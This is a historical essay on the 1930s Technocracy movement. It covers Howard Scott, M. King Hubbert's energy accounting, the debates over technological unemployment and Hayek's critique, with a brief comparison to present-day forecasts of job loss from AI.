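# The 1930s Technocracy movement as a precedent for AI-era visions of rule by experts

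## How Technocracy rose and collapsed

Technocracy was a social movement in the United States and Canada that wanted engineers and scientists to run the economy in place of businessmen and politicians. Spelled with a small t, technocracy means any arrangement in which technical experts, rather than elected politicians, make the main decisions. The movement's leaders blamed machines for the mass unemployment of the Great Depression and proposed to count energy instead of money. The movement was a national sensation in December 1932 and January 1933. By February journalists were declaring it dead, although one branch kept growing through the later 1930s. The technology industry has recently revived interest in the movement. In *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, the historian Jill Lepore (2025) argued that the movement's manuals already contain much of what Musk attempted in Washington.

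### The word and the Technical Alliance

William Henry Smyth, an engineer in California, used the word "technocracy" in print in February 1919, in the first of several articles for the journal *Industrial Management*. He meant something fairly mild by it. In December 1932, after the word had become famous, he wrote to *The Nation* to claim it and described a scientific reorganisation of national resources that would "effect the will of the people". Howard Scott, who had made the word famous, gave Smyth no credit. In *History and Purpose of Technocracy*, a pamphlet of letters to an economist, Scott (1965) said that others had used the word as early as 1882 and that his own group had derived it from Greek.

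The economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) supplied much of Technocracy's theory. In essays of 1919, collected as *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen argued that the owners of industry had turned from making things to managing finance, and that they held output below what the machines could produce to keep prices up. He thought that engineers, who understood the machines, could push the owners' agents aside and run industry themselves as a "soviet of technicians" if enough of them agreed on a plan. They would first need a long campaign of inquiry and publicity so that the public understood the plan. They would also need a common understanding with the workers in transport and heavy industry. Veblen expected neither soon, and he ended the essays by assuring the well-to-do that they had nothing to fear "just yet".

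Scott met Veblen in New York in 1918, and both names appeared on the prospectus of the Technical Alliance, a group formed in 1919 or 1920 to survey American industry and its waste. Scott was chief engineer. The listed members included Charles Steinmetz of General Electric and the physicist Richard Tolman, but it is doubtful how much the list meant. *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, a thesis by Adair (1970), reports that a colleague of Veblen's wrote that nobody had consulted most of these men, Veblen included. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited to New York to lecture on the engineer's place in society, interviewed Scott and could not believe that he was a trained technician. The Alliance completed some studies, including one of the lumber industry for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical labour union. It fell apart in the spring of 1921, after Scott refused to give a committee the accounts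 it had asked for.

Scott always played down Veblen's influence. He said that he had read nothing of Veblen's before September 1918 and had objected to the soviet of technicians. The Technocrats also insisted that the term "Price System", which they used for any economy that distributes goods through money and prices, was their own. But Adair found the term in Veblen's early work, written before Veblen had contact with any of them, which is evidence against Scott's account.

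### Columbia and the craze

Scott spent most of the 1920s in Greenwich Village, lecturing acquaintances on energy. His prospects improved when he won over M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist who later became known for his theory of peak oil, and Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University. Rautenstrauch found him a room, and an architects' relief committee supplied twenty or thirty unemployed draftsmen. In 1930 or 1931 (accounts differ), the Alliance's old project resumed as the Energy Survey of North America, which would chart a century of farming and industry by output, labour and energy. In 1932 the organisers formed the Committee on Technocracy.

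The Technocrats planned 3,000 charts, and by August 1932 the draftsmen had finished about 150. In December, Time's *Science* column reported that charts of about fifty industries were ready for display, and that there was talk of 300 more that the Technocrats considered too significant to reveal. The movement's public claims went far beyond its research. *A Fact Laboratory*, a newspaper report of January 1933, says Rautenstrauch called the group a fact laboratory "with nothing to sell", while Scott was telling audiences that the economic system was bound to collapse.

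Scott first presented findings on 15 June 1932, at a New York meeting of the American Statistical Association. The *New York Times* described the survey in August, and an editorial five days later mildly suggested that he went beyond a scientist's competence when he predicted the system's doom. Weeklies took up the subject in the autumn. In December it appeared in sermons and radio jokes.

Technocracy drew attention partly because it was the first of the Depression's new movements to reach the unemployed, who numbered at least 11 million by March 1932. It also had Columbia University's name behind it and charts that, its supporters said, had predicted the crash. The timing probably helped too, because the craze came in the winter between Herbert Hoover's defeat in November 1932 and Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March 1933, when there was no new government programme to compare it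 with.

Newspaper coverage and pamphlet sales are the firmest measure of the movement's size. Lepore counts more than 100 stories in the *New York Times* in the four months from November 1932 to March 1933, and another count finds more than 100 from December to February alone. The Angelus Press, on the West Coast, reported selling 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks, though these are the publisher's own figures. In January, *Time*'s Science column listed a newsreel, a new dance at the Roseland ballroom and a shop in Monrovia, California, that was holding a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale".

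Membership figures are much less reliable. One figure, 250,000, recurs. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* says Technocracy clubs across the country may have had that many members in early 1933, while Lepore gives slightly more for one branch at the movement's height. The figure probably comes from a May 1933 announcement by the Continental Committee on Technocracy, a rival organisation that expressly disowned Scott. The New Zealand Evening Post's *Technocrats Today* (1933) reprinted the announcement from the *New York Times*. It also gave the number of local units as "more than seventy", which would mean about 3,500 members in each, whereas Scott's organisation chartered a section once it had 25. Adair calls the membership claim clearly inflated.

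Scott's own membership claims are no more reliable. He claimed half a million members in California alone in 1934, but no evidence supports the figure. His organisation kept its real figures secret even from members, and its Vancouver section once announced a gain of 461 per cent in a year without giving the starting number.

### January 1933

Doubts about Scott himself came first. On 26 December 1932 Time reported that professors at Ohio State University had withdrawn their names as sponsors of his lecture, and that the *New York Herald Tribune* had looked into his past. None of the editors and tycoons who had received him could say for certain where he came from or had studied. Colleagues in the Technical Alliance had wrongly believed that he held a doctorate from the technical university at Charlottenburg in Germany. Scott said he had been chief technician of the whole project at Muscle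 Shoals, the site of a wartime nitrate plant. According to testimony in the Congressional Record, he was working in a cement-pouring gang there in 1918, then talked his way into building an electric furnace and lost the job when he produced nothing. He later ran a small New Jersey business that made paint and floor polish, delivering the products himself and showing customers how to use them.

Politicians had a simpler objection. Al Smith, a former governor of New York, said in early January that the country had just finished "an era of government by engineers", meaning Hoover's presidency, and had not seemed to like it. *Technocracy*, a British socialist critique, repeated the joke.

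The sociologist Henry Elsner counted the controversial articles for and against Technocracy in two newspapers over five weeks. His count, which Adair reproduces, shows how opinion in the press moved.

| Week | *New York Times*, for | *New York Times*, against | *Detroit News*, for | *Detroit News*, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–31 December 1932 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1–7 January 1933 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
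| 8–14 January | 6 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15–21 January | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 22–28 January | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Articles against Technocracy outnumbered those for it in both newspapers from the start, though two newspapers are a small sample. The *Times* ran 10 articles for and 17 against up to 14 January, then 8 for and 21 against in the next two weeks. In the Detroit paper the argument mostly stopped, falling from 21 articles in the first three weeks to 4 in the last two.

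The turning point came on 13 January, when Scott addressed a dinner for 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, in a speech broadcast nationwide by radio. He had a chance to say what the Technocrats wanted done, but he spoke mostly about the growth of energy use. He said that 20 million unemployed within eighteen months was a conservative estimate if present trends continued. On the question of a remedy, he said that "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power" and that he would leave the rest to tomorrow.

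People remembered the speech's delivery at least as well as its content. Charles Bonner, later a leader of the Continental Committee, called the speech the crisis point of the early movement and blamed Scott's ineptness more than his words. A magazine writer recalled a jumble of unfinished sentences. The text that Scott's followers reprinted for decades reads smoothly, but they seem to have tidied it. Time quoted Scott boasting that his group had produced "the most potent 14,000 words that have been written up to date", but in the reprint he claims only that the 14,000 words have "done their work well". American Heritage quotes an almost unparseable sentence about "institutional fascism" that is plain English in the reprint. Scott first said that he had got up from a sickbed to speak, and later that he had been under the influence of a drug.

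Organised engineers disowned Scott within days. The American Engineering Council called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", and Science News ran an item on 28 January 1933 headlined *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy*. Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, denied on 18 January that the university had any academic connection with the movement. On 24 January, newspapers reported that Rautenstrauch and three other leading members of the survey had broken with Scott. According to the script of that day's *L. T. Sunoco Oil Broadcast*, a radio news bulletin, the four said that the publicity had been premature and had confused people about the aims of the work, and that they disagreed with some of Scott's statements and attitudes. They said they would continue the research under another name. Scott, reportedly ill with influenza, let it be known that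 he had accepted their resignations.

On 29 January the *Times* ran an article titled "Technocracy Cult Now Is On The Wane". Three days later Bruce Bliven wrote in *The New Republic* that the craze was about over and would soon take its place with miniature golf.

### Loeb's committee and Scott's organisation

The remaining movement split in two. A group of writers and publishers had set up the Continental Committee on Technocracy to answer the public's questions and leave Scott free for research. After the break at Columbia, someone asked Scott whether he would run the movement democratically. He said nothing, but his companion Eleanor Steele, whom he later married, replied that of course it would be democratic, "but Howard should always have the power of veto". This exchange led the committee to separate from Scott. Harold Loeb, who wrote *Life in a Technocracy*, soon became its executive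 director. He saw no need to replace the system of government, and thought an elected government could have one of its departments run industry.

The two sides met in Chicago in June 1933, at a convention that might have reunited them. *Time* reported Scott as saying that anyone who wilfully refused to join would be lined up with bayonets. Scott denied having advocated force, but his account of these months was unreliable, whether from poor memory or self-interest. In 1964 he placed the Chicago meeting before the break with Columbia, although the break had come five months before the meeting. Loeb recalled that after Chicago, people who favoured a picked group waiting to seize power went with Scott, while the utopians and left-wing liberals came to the committee.

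Loeb's committee gradually became part of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform. In February 1934 it applied for federal money to survey what American industry could produce, and Loeb earned $45 a week as the survey's director. The committee's branches kept merging with other reform groups. In Washington State, most of the organisation joined a coalition that took over the state's Democratic Party. By the end of 1936 the committee no longer existed.

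Technocracy Incorporated, Scott's organisation, forbade such alliances. It put recruits through a study course of fifteen to twenty weekly meetings. Most of its followers were in the western states and western Canada, and in 1937 Scott spoke in 64 places, 30 of them Canadian. He toured in a grey suit and a grey car with red-lined wheels. Members copied both, and they also used a salute and an emblem, the monad, that resembles the yin-yang sign. Outsiders thought all this looked fascist. Adair estimates from the number of sections and the volume of literature that membership peaked between 1938 and 1940, long after the date most histories give for the movement's end.

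Canada banned the organisation in 1940 because, Lepore writes, it feared that members were plotting against the government or the war effort. Police arrested several of them, including Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather. The government lifted the ban in 1943. By then Technocracy Incorporated was clearly supporting the war and calling for "total conscription". In 1947 members drove hundreds of grey vehicles up the coast from Los Angeles to Vancouver, with a war-surplus searchlight on one truck and a grey aeroplane overhead, but the display did little for recruitment. Scott had predicted that the Price System would collapse in 1937, then that it would collapse before 1940. It still had not collapsed in 1948, when the organisation split again and began its long decline.

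### Why it failed

Lepore attributes the movement's failure mainly to the New Deal. She grants that its ideas could not bear scrutiny and that it had little means of achieving its aims, but argues that "the chief reason for technocracy's failure was democracy's success". Scott's exposure and the loss of Columbia's name better explain the crash in publicity. Newspapers lost interest in January 1933, and the broadcast, the resignations and Bliven's verdict all came at least a month before Roosevelt's inauguration in March.

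Lepore's account explains the following years better. The New Deal gave reform-minded Technocrats an alternative to the movement, and Loeb's committee was asking for federal money within a year. Scott complained that Roosevelt's administration had hired practically every old associate of his, including Leon Henderson, Stuart Chase, Bassett Jones and Loeb. He had good reason to exaggerate his own importance to Roosevelt, but Adair's account of Loeb's survey confirms part of the list. However, Technocracy Incorporated grew until 1938 or later, which is harder for Lepore to explain. Some of that growth was in Canada, beyond the reach of Roosevelt's programmes, and so fits her argument, but some was in California, where the programmes did apply. Membership lists by place and year would settle whether the growth contradicts her argument.

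In *Technocracy and the American dream* (1977), William Akin attributed the movement's decline to the Technocrats' failure to develop a political philosophy that could reconcile rule by a technical elite with democracy. He rejected the view that the New Deal caused the decline. He also argued that the movement never had a workable theory of how to bring change about. This is a separate failure, since a movement could have a plan for taking power and still be undemocratic.

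There is good evidence for Akin's point about the missing plan. Scott told the largest audience he ever had that he had no such plan, and the movement kept splitting over what members should do, first with Loeb and then inside Technocracy Incorporated. In 1935 its Vancouver bulletin scolded members who wanted "activity". Adair's comparison with Social Credit, though made for another purpose, also supports Akin. Social Credit, a Canadian movement for monetary reform, won the government of Alberta in 1935 with ideas that were not obviously better than Scott's. Loeb's committee is harder to reconcile with Akin's argument, because it accepted democracy and took part in ordinary politics, yet disappeared decades before Scott's organisation did. Perhaps the movement needed a political route but could not survive taking one, because once Loeb's followers had settled for elections and public works,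 they were offering the same thing as other reformers who had better prospects.

Edwin Layton, the historian of American engineering, dismissed Scott's movement as "a grotesque parody" of an earlier revolt inside the profession by engineers who had tried to free their work from business control. His description suggests that the movement claimed the authority of engineers without having their support, and collapsed when they said so. That explanation would be strong if few members were engineers, and there are signs that few were. Technocracy Incorporated set out to recruit technicians who would take over the switchboards when the Price System failed. By about 1937 it was conceding that a Technocrat was not necessarily an expert, and was giving members the job of persuading the real experts to stay at their posts.

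Scott's aims may have differed too much from those of the reforming engineers for his movement to count as a parody of their revolt. They wanted better-run factories and more say for their profession, and he was interested in neither. "Who in hell wants to be efficient with a shovel", he wrote, when the point was to get rid of shovelling. He wanted to abolish both prices and political parties, which puts him nearer to the many people between the wars, in Europe as well as America, who were looking for an alternative to both capitalism and socialism. The engineering societies had little influence over these people. By the movement's own count, 2,500 people came to hear Scott in Calgary in 1937, and 6,000 in Los Angeles.

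## The claim that machines had made mass unemployment permanent

Howard Scott told his audiences what he thought had caused the Depression before he offered a remedy. He said that machines let the country do its work with fewer people every year, and that the lost jobs would not come back. Several economists who criticised Scott in 1933 agreed that the loss of jobs to machines, usually called technological unemployment, was a real problem. They disputed only that it was permanent.

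### What the Energy Survey measured

Each chart planned for the survey would cover one commodity, such as steel, cement or corn. Time's *Technocrats* reported in 1932 that a chart would show how much the industry produced each year, how much energy it used, how many people it employed and the hours they worked. Dividing the hours by the output gives man-hours per unit, and the argument about jobs depends on how fast that number falls.

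The Technocrats deliberately avoided measuring in money. In *Introduction to Technocracy*, the movement's authorised book, Ackerman, Ward and colleagues (1933) complained that economists were preoccupied with ownership and prices and ignored the speed of technical change. The Technocrats preferred the calorie and the joule, which, unlike the dollar, stay the same from year to year. This makes some sense, because steel can get cheaper even if it takes just as many hours to make.

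But measuring in energy also produced comparisons that sounded more alarming than they were. Ackerman and colleagues put a man's work at about 1.5 million foot-pounds in an eight-hour day, or roughly a tenth of a horsepower. On that basis Scott could say that a turbine of 300,000 horsepower equalled nine million men (three million at a time, in three shifts) and needed about half a dozen operators. The arithmetic is right, but nobody had ever employed nine million men to do that work, so the turbine had not displaced them.

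The Technocrats told Time that American employment had peaked in 1918 and production in 1929. Even if factories returned to the 1929 rate of production, they said, half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work. They also said a hundred men, working steadily in fewer than a dozen plants, could make all the bricks the country needed.

These claims came from the first 150 or so charts, and the later research seems not to have filled the gap. Finished results would naturally have appeared in M. King Hubbert's *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), the textbook of Technocracy Incorporated, but Hubbert took his production curves from government yearbooks and trade statistics. The survey had set out to measure man-hours per unit, yet he described his curve for this as a composite of "such fragmentary data as are available".

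### Checks on the productivity figures

John Van Deventer, editor of the trade journal *Iron Age*, checked the survey's figures and found many errors, two of which appear in *Denouement*, Simon Fraser University's teaching page on the movement. Scott claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold in fifty years, but Van Deventer found a 23-fold rise. Scott also claimed that flour workers produced 30,000 barrels per person per day, when the true figure was 500. In an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nation's Newest Fad for Depression Struck Americans*, the Harvard economist E. S. Mason mentioned reports of a twentyfold exaggeration about steel.

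Some of the exaggeration came from counting only the people at the machine. Scott liked to cite a road-building machine that laid eight miles of surface a day with two workers. The socialist writer Paul Temple, in his 1944 article *Technocracy*, pointed out that the machine also needed about thirty-five trucks to supply it and a large gang of labourers to build its feeder lanes. Temple was hostile to the movement and was writing a decade later, but his objection applies to any figure of this kind. Other figures changed from one report to the next. In the summer of 1932, a new machine was reported to make 540 light bulbs a minute and replace 10,000 men. In December, Time's *Technocrat* put its output at 442 a minute but still gave the number of men replaced as 10,000.

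The Technocrats gave Time figures on steel as an example of machines replacing men, but those figures show that the total amount of work in the industry grew. They reported 600 million man-hours for 11 million tons in 1900, and 770 million man-hours for 58 million tons in 1929. They gave the 1900 rate as 70 man-hours a ton, but their own totals give about 55. The 1929 rate was about 13, so even after this correction the hours needed for a ton fell by roughly three quarters. Total hours still rose by 28 per cent because output rose fivefold.

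Temple thought that errors like these did not affect the main point, since everyone could see that machines were displacing labour. That seems fair, because a 23-fold rise in productivity would be enough for Scott's argument if output had stopped growing.

### The arithmetic of jobs

Hubbert calculated an industry's total man-hours by multiplying the number of units it produced by the man-hours each unit took. In terms of jobs, employment equals output divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever output per worker grows faster than output.

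In an example with invented numbers, productivity rises by 3 per cent a year and output by 1 per cent. Employment then falls by about 2 per cent a year (1.01 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.981), and after ten years about 18 per cent of the jobs have gone. If output grows by 5 per cent a year instead, employment rises by nearly 2 per cent a year with the same productivity growth.

Hubbert estimated that mining a ton of coal took 12 man-hours in about 1830 and 1.33 a century later, an average fall of about 2.2 per cent a year. But he also found that coal output had grown by about 7 per cent a year from 1860 to 1910. At those rates, the mines needed more labour every year despite the machinery.

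Hubbert understood this, and his argument was better than Scott's slogans. He drew one curve for output, which rose steeply and then flattened, and another for man-hours per unit, which kept falling. Multiplying them gave a third curve, for employment, which rose at first and then fell permanently. He thought employment had already begun this decline. By his figures, it had peaked in farming in 1910, in pig iron in 1919, in mining in 1920 and in car-making in 1923, six years before car production did. He put the peak for industry as a whole at about January 1920.

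Hubbert used the same curves against Karl Compton and Robert Millikan, prominent physicists who had argued on the radio that science creates jobs. One of their examples was that car factories employed more people than wagon-makers ever had. Hubbert replied that the car industry had developed while overall output was growing fast, and that later industries would not have this advantage.

His reply works only if output had levelled off. Lewis Corey stated this condition more clearly in *The Economics of Technology*, a Marxist analysis of the same period. He argued that displaced workers stay unemployed only if production expands too slowly to absorb them or if working hours do not fall as productivity rises. Hubbert himself acknowledged that the alternative to growing unemployment was to keep shortening the working day.

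### Why output was supposed to level off

Hubbert's main evidence was the shape of industrial growth curves. The biologist Raymond Pearl had bred fruit flies in a bottle and found that their numbers grew by a steady percentage at first, then more slowly, then not at all. Hubbert saw the same S-shape in American industry. In the *Study Course* he dated the start of the slowdown to about 1885 for railway track, 1905 for pig iron, 1912 for total energy and 1921 for cars. He also calculated that if coal use had gone on growing by 7 per cent a year, the country would have exhausted its known reserves by 2033. He was right that no physical quantity can grow by a fixed percentage for ever.

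But he wrote that shortages of resources had so far done little to slow production. He thought it had slowed mainly because people had reached the limit of what they could consume, given what the Price System allowed them to buy. People could eat and wear only so much, and by 1929 there was already about one car for every family. He added that new machines were smaller than the ones they replaced, and that industry could get much of its metal from scrap.

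Hubbert treated two different limits on demand as one. A family that owns all the coats it wants has reached a limit something like the flies' bottle, but a family that cannot afford a coat could be buying again within a year if wages or public spending rose. In 1933, with millions out of work, much of the missing demand must have come from people who could not afford to buy. Hubbert's curves could not separate the two limits, because they showed only how much industry had produced.

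The curves also left out most of the places where new jobs were appearing, because they tracked coal, iron, railways and cars. Hubbert thought that total energy use covered every industry, new or old, but a nurse or a shop assistant adds very little to it. *Soundness Doubted* (1933), an item in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, reported census figures compiled by the American business economist Virgil Jordan. Manufacturing employed 102 of every 1,000 Americans in 1920 and 95 in 1930, a relative loss of about 850,000 jobs. Other occupations made up the loss and took on about another 500,000 people. The census came too early to show the worst of the Depression, but it covers the decade after Hubbert's supposed turning point.

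In *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, Dankert (1933) stages an imaginary debate between people who fear machines and people who do not. The second group asks why anyone should have discovered only now that there is not enough work for everyone, when machinery has been changing for more than a century. Even some of those who fear machines concede that a permanent shortage of jobs is impossible, because human wants keep expanding. They still consider the short-run losses serious, since many displaced workers have not found other jobs quickly. Mason was less sure about the long run. He said the economy had always reabsorbed its workers but had become "far more inelastic" than in the previous century.

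### The predictions and the 1940s

Technocracy Incorporated once claimed that its predictions had "almost the same mathematical and scientific exactitude" as astronomers' forecasts of an eclipse. Several were specific enough to check. Scott had forecast 20 million unemployed for the middle of 1934, but the official figure for that year was about 11 million, lower than the year before. He also told Time that every future depression would be worse than the last. Hubbert's figures made that look plausible, since pig iron production had fallen by 27 per cent in the slump of 1893–94, 38 per cent in 1908, 57 per cent in 1921 and 79 per cent after 1929. But no American slump since has been as deep and as long as the Great Depression.

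The collapse of the Price System kept moving. After Scott's dates of 1937 and "before 1940", a pamphlet of 1938, which Temple quotes, announced that research of "mathematical accuracy" put the system's limit at around 1943. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these annual unemployment rates for the United States:

| Year | Unemployment |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 24.9% |
| 1937 | 14.3% |
| 1940 | 14.6% |
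| 1941 | 9.9% |
| 1942 | 4.7% |
| 1943 | 1.9% |
| 1944 | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 1.9% |
| 1946 | 3.9% |
| 1947 | 3.9% |
| 1948 | 3.8% |
| 1949 | 5.9% |

Until 1940, a Technocrat could have found some support in these numbers. They overstate unemployment somewhat because they count people on government work relief as unemployed, but jobs did recover slowly. Fledderus and van Kleeck, in a 1944 study of technology and employment, noted that employment had lagged behind production between 1933 and 1937. A careful observer in 1938 might well have thought that Hubbert was right.

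The low unemployment rate in 1943 does not refute the claim on its own, because the government was buying whatever the factories could make and had put millions of men in uniform. The 1948 rate is better evidence, because it was below 4 per cent even though most of the soldiers had come home, the war orders had stopped, and machines were no less productive. Farm employment kept shrinking, much as Hubbert expected, but demand for other things had grown enough to employ the people who left farming.

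In 1964 Scott wrote that Technocracy "never had any philosophical predictions on the inevitable collapse of capitalism". Perhaps the word "philosophical" makes this true.

### Forecasts of job loss from AI

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He made this prediction when the American unemployment rate was about 4.2 per cent, whereas Scott was already living through mass unemployment and mistook a slump for a permanent trend.

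The arithmetic is the same, though. If output grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity would have to rise by about 4.2 per cent a year for employment to fall by a tenth in five years. If cheaper services led people to buy more of them, output would grow faster, and productivity would have to rise faster still. A forecast that considers only how much office work AI can do therefore leaves out output growth, as Scott's did.

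This time could be different because AI may also do the newly created jobs. A bottle-making machine could not keep accounts or nurse the sick, so a displaced bottle-maker could at least hope to learn work that no machine did. If AI systems could learn most new kinds of work as fast as people and do them more cheaply, demand could keep growing without employing many people, because new industries would need few workers from the start. Unlike Hubbert's argument, this one does not depend on demand levelling off. It does depend on AI being cheaper than people at nearly all new work, including physical work and work where customers want a human being. If people keep an advantage in enough of that work, spending can move there, as it moved to other occupations in the 1920s.

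## Energy accounting as a replacement for money

If machines left most people without wages, an economy would need another way to distribute what the machines made. The Technocrats proposed energy accounting, in which planners would record production and consumption in units of energy and give every adult an equal claim on the output. M. King Hubbert described the scheme in most detail in the *Technocracy Study Course*.

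Hubbert thought money was unsuitable for distributing goods. Prices change, so a government that issues 200 billion dollars to buy a year's output cannot be sure that the money will still be enough in December. People can save money, which leaves goods unsold and makes factories cut production. They can also steal it or use it for bribes, and those who accumulate the most can eventually buy control of the economy. The Technocrats already used energy as their measure because its units do not change as prices do. Hubbert designed the energy certificate, a personal claim on goods, to deal with the other problems.

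### The energy budget

The planners would draw up a budget for two years at a time. Hubbert chose two years because the continent's full industrial cycle, which included growing Cuban sugar cane, took somewhat more than one. They would look at the available fuel and equipment and decide how much energy the continent could afford to use. From that total they would subtract the energy needed for new plant, roads and houses, and then the energy for shared services such as hospitals, schools and local transport. They would divide the rest equally:

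share per person = (total energy − plant − shared services) ÷ population

"Population" here means men and women over 25, because the planners would already have set aside energy for the care and education of children.

In an invented example, a community of 100 adults has 10,000 units of energy for a two-year period. Industrial plant uses 3,000 and shared services use 2,000, which leaves 5,000, or 50 units for each adult. The planners divide the energy a factory uses by the number of items it makes, and deduct that amount from the buyer's share for each item. If a coat took 4 units to make, every buyer gives up 4 units for it.

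The allotment was an upper limit, and Hubbert expected most people to find it inconvenient to spend all of it. If the planners allowed for the energy in four billion tons of coal and people bought goods that took only three billion tons to produce, the other billion would stay in the ground.

### A certificate in one person's name

An energy certificate would work rather like a traveller's cheque. It would be blank until its holder spent it, and nobody else could use it. The holder could not lend it or give it away, and any unspent amount would lapse at the end of the period. At each purchase, the shop would punch the item and its energy cost into the certificate and send it to a central office, so that nobody could spend it again.

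Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938) gives an example of a purchase. A man with 13,090 units left buys a pair of shoes for 23 units, and a machine punches the remaining 13,067 into his next certificate. The cancelled certificate shows that the shoes were size 11 and that he bought them at 9:05 p.m. on the 205th day of the year. It also shows his sex, the district where he was born, and his job as number 11 of the 22 blowing-engine operators in a blast furnace department. Certificates are valid for 14 to 15 months in the pamphlet, compared with two years in Hubbert's version.

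The main purpose of this detail was to keep shops stocked, but the pamphlet also noted that officials could, if necessary, trace a person's movements across the continent from his purchases. People would own only clothes and personal implements, and would pay to use a car by time and distance. Because people could not pool their certificates or buy a printing press, anyone who disagreed with the planners would have found it hard to start a newspaper.

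### Work from 25 to 45

Hubbert promised a four-hour working day, with four days on and three days off, and 78 consecutive days of holiday a year. That comes to 165 days, or 660 hours, of work a year. People would work from age 25 to 45, and their income would continue until they died. A whole working life would take 13,200 hours, which someone working 40 hours a week with two weeks' holiday a year completes in less than seven years. Hubbert allowed for longer days of six or perhaps eight hours during a transition, while the continent rebuilt its plant.

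Hubbert expected much of the saving to come from keeping equipment in use more of the time. Seven groups of workers would have different days off, and six shifts would keep the factories running day and night. Everyone would work each shift equally often, so about a third of a person's working hours would fall between midnight and eight in the morning. Hubbert estimated that the average car ran for about one hour in 24. If people shared cars and kept them running half the time, a tenth as many would be enough. Razor blades that lasted three years instead of three days would make about 99 per cent of the razor-blade factories unnecessary.

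### Two goods with the same energy cost

Energy accounting is most useful for comparing different ways of making the same thing. Hubbert gave the example of car tyres. A tyre that takes 100 units of energy to make and lasts 20,000 miles works out at 5 units per thousand miles. One that takes 120 units and lasts 30,000 miles works out at 4, and one that takes 600 units and lasts 100,000 miles works out at 6. The 30,000-mile tyre is the best of the three if they all need about the same labour and materials.

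The method fails when two goods take the same energy but differ in what else they need. Suppose that in the community of 100 adults a chair and a violin each take 10 units of energy. Anyone can make a chair in a couple of hours. A violin takes 200 hours of a trained maker's time, and the community has two makers. On Hubbert's timetable each works 1,320 hours in two years, so together they finish 13 violins. If 40 people want one at 10 units, 27 go without, although they have enough certificates and the community has enough energy to make the violins.

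In a market, the price of violins would rise until only 13 buyers were left. The Technocrats could have kept equal, expiring incomes and still charged more for scarce things. This would have avoided the common complaint that the rich get the violins, because with equal incomes they would have gone to the people willing to give up the most for them. But that charge would have been a price, and the Technocrats wanted to abolish the Price System altogether.

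The technocrats deliberately left labour out of the calculation. Technocracy Inc. explained that human energy made up less than 2 per cent of all energy consumed. That may well be physically correct, but it has little to do with why violins are scarce. Few people have the skill to make them, and those people could spend their hours making something else.

Hubbert's short working life would have made such shortages worse. A surgeon who works 2,000 hours a year for 35 years works 70,000 hours in total, more than five times as many as one who follows Hubbert's timetable and retires at 45. The planners would have had to train five surgeons to do the work of one, and their accounts would have recorded hardly any energy for the surgeons' time.

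### Consumption records as a guide to production

The Technocrats said that people's purchases would determine what was produced. "What we buy we vote for", Technocracy Incorporated wrote in its information brief *Energy Accounting* (1955). Hubbert compared the central office to the control room of a power station. The office's staff would see each day what people were buying in every district, along with the stocks and rate of work at every stage of production, and would adjust output to match.

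This would work for many goods. If shoes sell faster in Chicago, and idle machines and ordinary workers are available to make more, the planners need only the sales record.

The sales record would not show how many violins to make. It would show 13 sales, because the community made only 13. A waiting list would reveal the other 27 buyers, but supplying them would take more violin makers, perhaps drawn from the people training as toolmakers. Neither the sales record nor the energy cost shows whether 27 violins are worth the lost tools. If only 15 people would still want a violin at 40 of their 50 units, the shortage is small, but the planners could not find that out while they charged everyone 10.

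Generous allotments make purchases even less informative. Someone with more units than he can spend gives up nothing when he buys a violin, so the purchase does not show whether he wanted the violin more than something else.

Technocracy Inc. conceded that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". It compared the coming abundance to air, which nobody buys or sells because it is plentiful. If every good were as plentiful as air, violins would not run short, but there would also be no reason to charge 23 units for a pair of shoes. Goods need a charge only if they could run short, and the energy used to make them is the right basis for that charge only if energy is the one thing in short supply.

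### Hayek's objection

In *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised theories he called social "energetics", which scientists and engineers such as Ernest Solvay, Wilhelm Ostwald and Frederick Soddy had proposed since before the First World War. In *Engineers and Planners*, a part of the same book, he included the Technocrats in this group. Hayek thought they were all wrong to conclude that, because physics can reduce everything to quantities of energy, planners should treat things as interchangeable amounts of energy and disregard what people could use them for. Such planners would treat a chair and a violin as equivalent if each took 10 units of energy to make.

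He also saw no special merit in saving one scarce resource at the expense of the others. Engineers like to get as much power as possible out of a given amount of fuel, but the method that does this best is often the one that would make sense if capital were unlimited. Building the more efficient machine takes people and materials away from making things that people need now. The 30,000-mile tyre saves energy, but it could still be a poor choice if it needed a new factory while the old one stood idle.

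Another of Hayek's arguments applies to the first line of the energy budget. Hubbert's planners would have needed to estimate what the country could produce before they could share anything out. Hayek held that such estimates usually have no clear meaning, because they assume that a single mind has all the knowledge scattered among millions of people and can make everyone act on it. What a country can actually produce depends on how people organise the work.

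The scattered knowledge Hayek had in mind is mostly mundane. One person knows that a machine is free this week, and another knows where to get a material quickly. Such facts change all the time, and national statistics omit them by design. Prices convey the part of this knowledge that matters to other people. An engineer can plan a bridge without asking why steel has become more expensive, because the higher price already gives him a reason to use less of it. Hayek admitted that prices recorded people's knowledge and wants "by no means faultlessly".

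### Whether better data and computing would help

More computing power would not make energy a workable unit of account. A computer with full information about the violin makers could work out what the community gives up for each violin, but the answer would reflect the makers' skill as well as the energy, so it would amount to a price. A planned economy can still use prices. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could set them, and Hayek wrote his best-known essay in reply.

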